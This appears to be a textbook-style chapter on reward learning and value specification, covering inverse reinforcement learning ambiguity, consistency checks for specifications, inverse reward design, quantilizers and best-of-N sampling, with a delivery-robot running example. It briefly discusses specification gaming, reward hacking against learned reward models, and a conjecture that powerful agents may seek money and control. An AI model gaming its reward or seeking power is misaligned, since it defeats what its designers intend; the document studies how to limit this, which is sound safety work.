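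Data from a second environment can expose the difference. In the alcove example, suppose a system watches the courier and learns the shaped reward, which gives 0.9 for turning left at the door and −1 for coming back. The system attaches these values to the actions rather than to the places they lead to. Then somebody bricks up the alcove, so turning left leaves her where she was. Under the learned reward, she could now get 0.9 at every step by turning left into the wall, for a total of 9, more than the 5 for delivering. If she delivers anyway, the system can reject that reward. If it never sees her in the changed building, a robot given the learned reward may spend its time driving into the wall.

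*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a general framework for how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave, and for why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward carries over to new environments if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even when the data don't identify the reward completely. (A transition matrix lists the chances of moving from each state to each other state.) It can also help to assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. According to the lecture note, this assumption determines the reward up to a constant in some environments but not in others.

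When agents respond to each other, a single example may reveal even less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer one player's reward from its best response to another player's policy. One fixed pair of policies is often not enough to recover the exact reward. The goal is therefore to find a reward that produces approximately the same responses, but the paper shows that one fixed pair can be insufficient even for this.

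All these results assume that the observed agent is optimal or departs from optimal behaviour in a known way. They can't rule out a courier who hates deliveries and always picks the worst plan by her own values, because she would act like an ordinary courier in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore distinguish this ambiguity from the kind that can be resolved by observing the agent in more environments. They also mention a third kind, which they call harmless, where adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change behaviour. Adding a constant is harmless only if the courier can't affect how long her task lasts.

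### Assuming something about human rationality

Ruling out the reversed courier requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, one about people's rewards or planning that observation can't supply. The most common is that people are *noisily rational*, which means they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. For two options, the standard model is the Bradley–Terry model with values as scores, where the odds of choosing one option over the other are e raised to the difference in their values. If the courier takes the lift 88% of the time and the stairs 12%, the lift must be worth about 2 more to her, since 88 ÷ 12 is about 7.3 and e² is about 7.4. Under the opposite assumption, that people are more likely to choose worse options, the same data would mean that the lift is worth about 2 less.

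Noisy rationality works well if people's mistakes are random, but many are systematic. Suppose the courier always underestimates Friday traffic and arrives late. A system that expects only random mistakes will become more confident each week that she likes to be late on Fridays.

Some researchers have replaced random noise with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred these together with the person's preferences. This accounts for the biases they include, but any others still look like preferences. A more flexible method starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the data. Starting there makes the ordinary courier far more likely than the reversed one.

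People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest looking for a minimal set that a machine could use. Asking the courier what she wants also relies on such an assumption. Her answer is itself behaviour, and a courier who always acts against her own goals would give the same answer. Even sincere reports of people's values can change with details as minor as the order of the questions.

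## Testing a specification and designing for its errors

Many of the collapses described above are detectable in a specification before any agent acts on it. The checks below look for seven of them. To see how they work, suppose several people have contributed to these instructions for the delivery robot:

1. If a parcel is for upstairs, take it up by the lift or the stairs.
2. Don't use the lift.
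3. Don't use the stairs.
4. If the lift stops with you inside, call the engineer.
5. "The parcel arrives" is good and "the vase breaks" is bad. Whatever follows from a good statement is good, and whatever follows from a bad statement is bad.
6. Every outcome with a delivery is at least as good as every outcome without one, and likewise for an intact vase and a charged battery.
7. If nobody is home, a neighbour is a better place for the parcel than the locker, the locker is better than the doormat, and the doormat is better than a neighbour.
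8. Each delivered parcel earns 1 point, with no discounting and no final day.

A trip upstairs always drains the robot's battery completely, but the robot keeps its charge if it stays behind. The vase is beside the charger, so the robot can break it whether or not it makes the trip.

### Seven checks

| Check | Input | Method | Cost | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are jointly satisfiable | rules, facts, situations the robot may face | ask a solver for an action that obeys every rule in each situation | exponential in the worst case, often fast in practice | no such action, and a set of rules that conflict |
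| Nothing is both good and bad overall | value judgements, closure rules | apply the closure rules to each pair of a good and a bad judgement | a few solver queries per pair | a proposition with both labels |
| Some reachable outcome is strictly better than another | ranking, facts about what the robot can do | find the reachable outcomes and compare them | low for a short list, but reachability can be hard to compute | all reachable outcomes tie |
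| No strict preference lies inside a cycle | comparisons | find strongly connected components | proportional to the number of options and comparisons | a strict preference within one component |
| No conditional rule holds only vacuously | rules, facts | ask whether each condition can hold while the robot obeys the other rules | one solver query per rule | a condition that never holds |
| Expected values are finite | utilities or rewards, beliefs, time span | prove a limit on the total | may need a proof by hand, since no program can settle every case | an infinite or undefined total |
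| Redescription doesn't change the verdicts | other descriptions of the same outcomes | recompute the verdicts and compare | one rerun per description, and no list is complete | a choice that depends on the wording |

Lines 1 to 3 pass a careless version of the first check, in which the solver only has to find some situation where the robot can obey all the rules. It can pick a day without parcels for upstairs. When there is a parcel for upstairs, no route obeys all three lines, and the solver can report them as the source of the conflict. Suppose the building manager agrees to drop line 2.

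This also repairs line 4. The robot could never get stuck in the lift while it obeyed the lift ban, so line 4 held vacuously. A solver given only the facts would have missed this, because lifts do sometimes stop. A condition that could hold may still never hold in practice, so the designer should also run vacuity checking on the finished robot.

Line 5 makes "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks" both good and bad. Line 6 fails because the robot can reach only DV–, D––, –VC and ––C, which are all partial successes and therefore tie. Line 6 could have passed a test on all eight outcomes, since complete success may still rank above the rest, but the robot can't achieve complete success. Replacing both lines with the earlier utilities (10 for delivery, 6 for the vase, 3 for the battery) gives the four outcomes utilities of 16, 10, 9 and 3.

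To check line 7, we draw an arrow from each option to every option it is at least as good as. A *strongly connected component* is a largest possible group in which we can follow the arrows from any member to any other. The line fails if a component contains a strict preference, as the one formed by the neighbour, the locker and the doormat does. Comparisons that pass this check are Suzumura consistent, so the designer can extend them to a complete ranking. Here the owner withdraws the claim that the doormat is better than a neighbour.

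Line 8 allows an infinite total and also fails under redescription. Suppose the robot has time to deliver either three books, wrapped together for one customer, or two letters for two customers. It prefers the letters by 2 to 1 if it counts parcels, but the books by 3 to 2 if it counts items. The designer decides to count everything for one customer as one delivery, and to have the robot add up its utilities over a single day. With at most 40 trips a day, the total is never more than 40 × 16 = 640, but the robot no longer has any reason to prepare for tomorrow.

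A contrived choice of features can reverse even the goal of keeping the vase intact, so it makes sense to limit the redescription check to descriptions that people or programs are likely to use. The designer should also rerun all the checks at the end, in case a repair has caused a new failure.

### Passing every check with the wrong values

The repaired specification passes all seven checks, but so does a version with the earlier typing mistake, which gives the intact vase −6 instead of 6. The four reachable outcomes then score 4, 10, −3 and 3, so the highest-scoring one is a delivery with a smashed vase. The checks compare parts of a specification with one another and with facts about the world, so they can't detect a mistake about what the owner wants.

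Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, demonstrate this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They altered one requirement at a time to introduce a plausible defect. For example, one original requirement was that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the altered version required the opposite. All 64 altered specifications remained consistent. Hall and Eiers detected 63 of the defects, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original. The designer of a new specification has no correct original to compare it with.

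A failed check doesn't always point to the right repair either. In the unaltered requirements, one rule stops the blood pump if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit, while another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the machine obeys the second rule, the first never applies, so the solver reported it as redundant. But deleting the first rule would remove the response to a failure of the second. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason to review a rule, not as sufficient reason to delete it.

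### Automating the checks

A solver needs formulas, but people usually write specifications in ordinary language. Language models can translate these specifications into formulas, but they often get the meaning wrong. In *FCP* (2026), all 98 AI-generated formal versions were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. Methods that relied on self-checking certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied, while the paper's own method certified none.

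Hall and Eiers use redescription to find unclear wording. A language model translates each requirement into a formula five times, and a solver tests whether the five formulas are equivalent. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the formulas were not all equivalent. For example, one rule covered blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another "200 to 400", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements, all the translations agreed, but an engineer still has to confirm that they match the intended meaning.

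Another option is to ask a model whether a formula matches its requirement, which *claimcheck* (2026) tested with frontier models. For contracts in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, a model given a single prompt disputed 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the cases in which the requirement contained the defect. Having a model translate the formula back into English without seeing the requirement, and then compare the two English texts, raised the share of correct judgements by 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points, averaged over the categories.

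Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used no formulas in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided OpenAI's published specification into 405 rules, grouped related rules with the same level of authority, and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which two rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict.

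| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed by reviewers | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| groups of related rules, no argument required | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
| groups of related rules, argument required | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

In one confirmed conflict, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that another program will read. One principle requires the model to translate without comment, while another requires it to point out false premises.

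Another of the five is less convincing. It pairs a principle that permits polite reassurance with one that forbids flattery. A model can comply with both by not giving the reassurance, which is permitted but not required. The paper counts two rules as inconsistent only if no response satisfies both, so these two are not inconsistent.

Nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in OpenAI's document, so we don't know how many the method missed. The method also defines a conflict as a clash between two rules, so it would find none in the first three lines of the robot's specification, where any two lines are compatible.

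Studies that start with known conflicts can measure how many a system misses. *SHACR* (2026), which checks rules for smart homes, found 80% of the rules involved in a conflict, and 78% of the rules it flagged were involved in one. It found 89% of direct contradictions but only 52% of conflicts that arise through effects on the environment, as when one rule heats a room while another opens the window. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver, found 83% of the conflicts and raised no false alarms. The two systems were tested on different data, so these figures don't show which is better.

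*Policy Central* (2026), which looks for conflicts in police rules, argues that finding more conflicts matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but never sees a missed conflict. The paper also warns against searching for similar passages and checking only those, because two rules can conflict without resembling each other. One of its scans compared 54 provisions with 885 sections in two and a half minutes for $1.60, which is cheap enough to repeat after every edit.

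Finding no conflict between policies is weaker evidence than finding one. The network-management system in *Can You Check That?* (2026), for example, can prove that two policies conflict but not that they are consistent. Rules that depend on a classifier are also harder to check. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) gives the example of mathematics and science, which are defined as separate categories, although a physics question can trigger both. A solver that treats the categories as separate will miss any conflict between their rules.

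### Leaving some comparisons uncertain

The owner could repair line 7 by withdrawing a comparison, but sometimes every comparison in a cycle seems compelling. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Consider four possible populations:

- **A** has a million people, each with a very high welfare of 100.
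- **A+** has the same people at 101, plus an enormous group whose lives are barely worth living, at 1.
- **B** has as many people as A+, all at 2.
- **B+** has the same number, all at 3.

Four plausible principles then produce a cycle.

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because everybody in A is better off and the added lives are worth living.
2. B is at least as good as A+, because it is equal and the enormous group gains.
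3. B+ is better than B, because everyone is better off.
4. A is at least as good as B+, because no number of barely worthwhile lives outweighs a population of very happy people.

By transitivity, A is better than itself, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. Philosophers usually respond by rejecting one of them. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to do that in a system that makes high-stakes decisions, because people disagree so much about which to reject. He proposes making the objective uncertain instead, and proves how much uncertainty this requires.

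One way is to let the ranking leave some pairs open. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be open, as the robot's original line 7 shows. Suppose only the comparison between the doormat and the neighbour is open. The neighbour is better than the locker, and the locker is better than the doormat, so by transitivity the neighbour is better than the doormat, and the comparison is not open after all. If the comparison between the locker and the doormat is also open, nothing follows about the doormat.

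The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. If a cycle has n comparisons, the probabilities of violating them can't all be below 1/n. The reason is that every complete ranking violates at least one comparison, so the n probabilities add up to at least 1. For line 7, the robot could give a probability of 1/3 to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- neighbour, locker, doormat
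- locker, doormat, neighbour
- doormat, neighbour, locker

Each of the owner's three comparisons holds in two of the rankings and fails in one, so the probability of violating any given comparison is 1/3.

The main difficulty is deciding what the agent should do when it is uncertain. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. If the specification gives each option a probability of being best, the robot could act when one is sufficiently more likely than the others, and otherwise ask a person. In the example, each place has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the robot would ask. If nobody answers, it still has to put the parcel somewhere or keep it. A robot that always chose the neighbour in such cases would behave just like one that ranked the neighbour first.

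Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and it is open to doubt because money and control are useful for many objectives. An agent might therefore seek them without knowing which objective is right.

His proposal makes an agent uncertain only where its principles conflict. The mistyped −6 is wrong but conflicts with nothing, so the robot would still smash the vase with full confidence.

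### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* makes an agent uncertain about things its designer may not have considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and probably wrote a reward that works well there:

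probability of the stated reward, given the true reward ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer tests the robot in a building with two equally long routes, one over carpet and one over tiles. She could write either "avoid carpet" or "avoid tiles", and she writes "avoid carpet". Let β be 1, and suppose that a route has a true value of −2 if it uses the surface she dislikes and 0 otherwise. If she dislikes carpet, "avoid carpet" leads to a true value of 0 and "avoid tiles" to −2, so the probability that she writes "avoid carpet" is e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If she dislikes tiles, it is 0.12. Starting from even odds, the robot now assigns a probability of 0.88 to her disliking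 carpet.

The test building had no wet floors, so her instruction provides no evidence about them. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three values for crossing a wet patch: −20, 0 and +20. In a new building, it can take 4 steps across a wet patch or 10 steps on dry tiles, and each step is worth −1.

| True value of crossing the wet patch | Wet route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −10 |
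| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +20 | 16 | −10 |
| average | −4 | −10 |
| worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally gives wet floors a value of 0 and crosses the patch. It makes the same choice if it averages over the three possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over several reward functions is the same as maximising a single reward function, their mean, so they have the agent choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the dry route.

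"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world where the designer had forgotten about lava. Agents that used the method and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than agents that optimized the reward as written. The problem was harder when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar types of terrain, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

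The main objection is that the agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. The robot would take the long way round even if wet patches were really worth +20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the agent will need to ask the designer about such cases.

Worst-case planning can also fail the redescription check. If we measure each route by how much better it is than the dry one, the wet route scores −14, 6 or 26. Its worst case is below 0, so the robot stays dry. If we instead measure each route against the wet one, the dry route scores 14, −6 or −26. Its worst case is now below 0, so the robot crosses the patch. The designer has to choose a reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by using typical behaviour in the training environment.

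The method also assumes that the designer's reward works well in that environment. If the test building contains a vase and the designer types −6, the resulting breakage counts as evidence that she wants broken vases. Using more environments can help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them. This method assumes that each reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, which is false if the designer copies the same typing mistake into every reward.

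### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A *quantilizer* limits the damage from a wrong utility function by staying close to behaviour the designer already trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised the proposal in *New paper* (2015). The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

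Suppose the designer has records of 1,000 deliveries by human couriers, and in one of them the courier broke a €200 vase. The mistyped utility function gives that delivery the highest score.

| Method | Chance of breaking the vase | Expected damage per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| imitate the couriers | 1 in 1,000 | €0.20 |
| quantilizer, top 10% | 1 in 100 | €2 |
| quantilizer, top 1% | 1 in 10 | €20 |
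| maximise the score | certain | €200 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of sampling directly from the trusted distribution, regardless of what the utility function omits. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times as large.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people occasionally do something catastrophic, multiplying the risk by ten may be unacceptable. The risk also accumulates, so over 100 deliveries the couriers have about a 10% chance of breaking at least one vase, while the 10% quantilizer has a 63% chance. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. They also can't find a solution that is absent from the trusted distribution, however good it is.

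*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. The guarantee holds if the stated reward leaves out costs, but not if it leaves out benefits of unlimited size. If the omitted part can be very good but only moderately bad, either pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee than anything in between.

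Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, and in all three they outperformed agents trained to maximise the stated reward. However, they clearly outperformed imitation only at controlling a hopping robot, and only when choosing from the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, although pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. This may be because the agents learned from a limited set of recorded examples and only approximated the distribution that the theorem assumes.

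Developers of language models often use a similar method called *best-of-N*. The model generates N responses, and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so best-of-10 has the same limit as a 10% quantilizer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is still open to reward hacking, because the reward model may be accurate only for typical responses. The paper proposes lowering the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. Like worst-case planning, this may also penalize an unusual but excellent answer.
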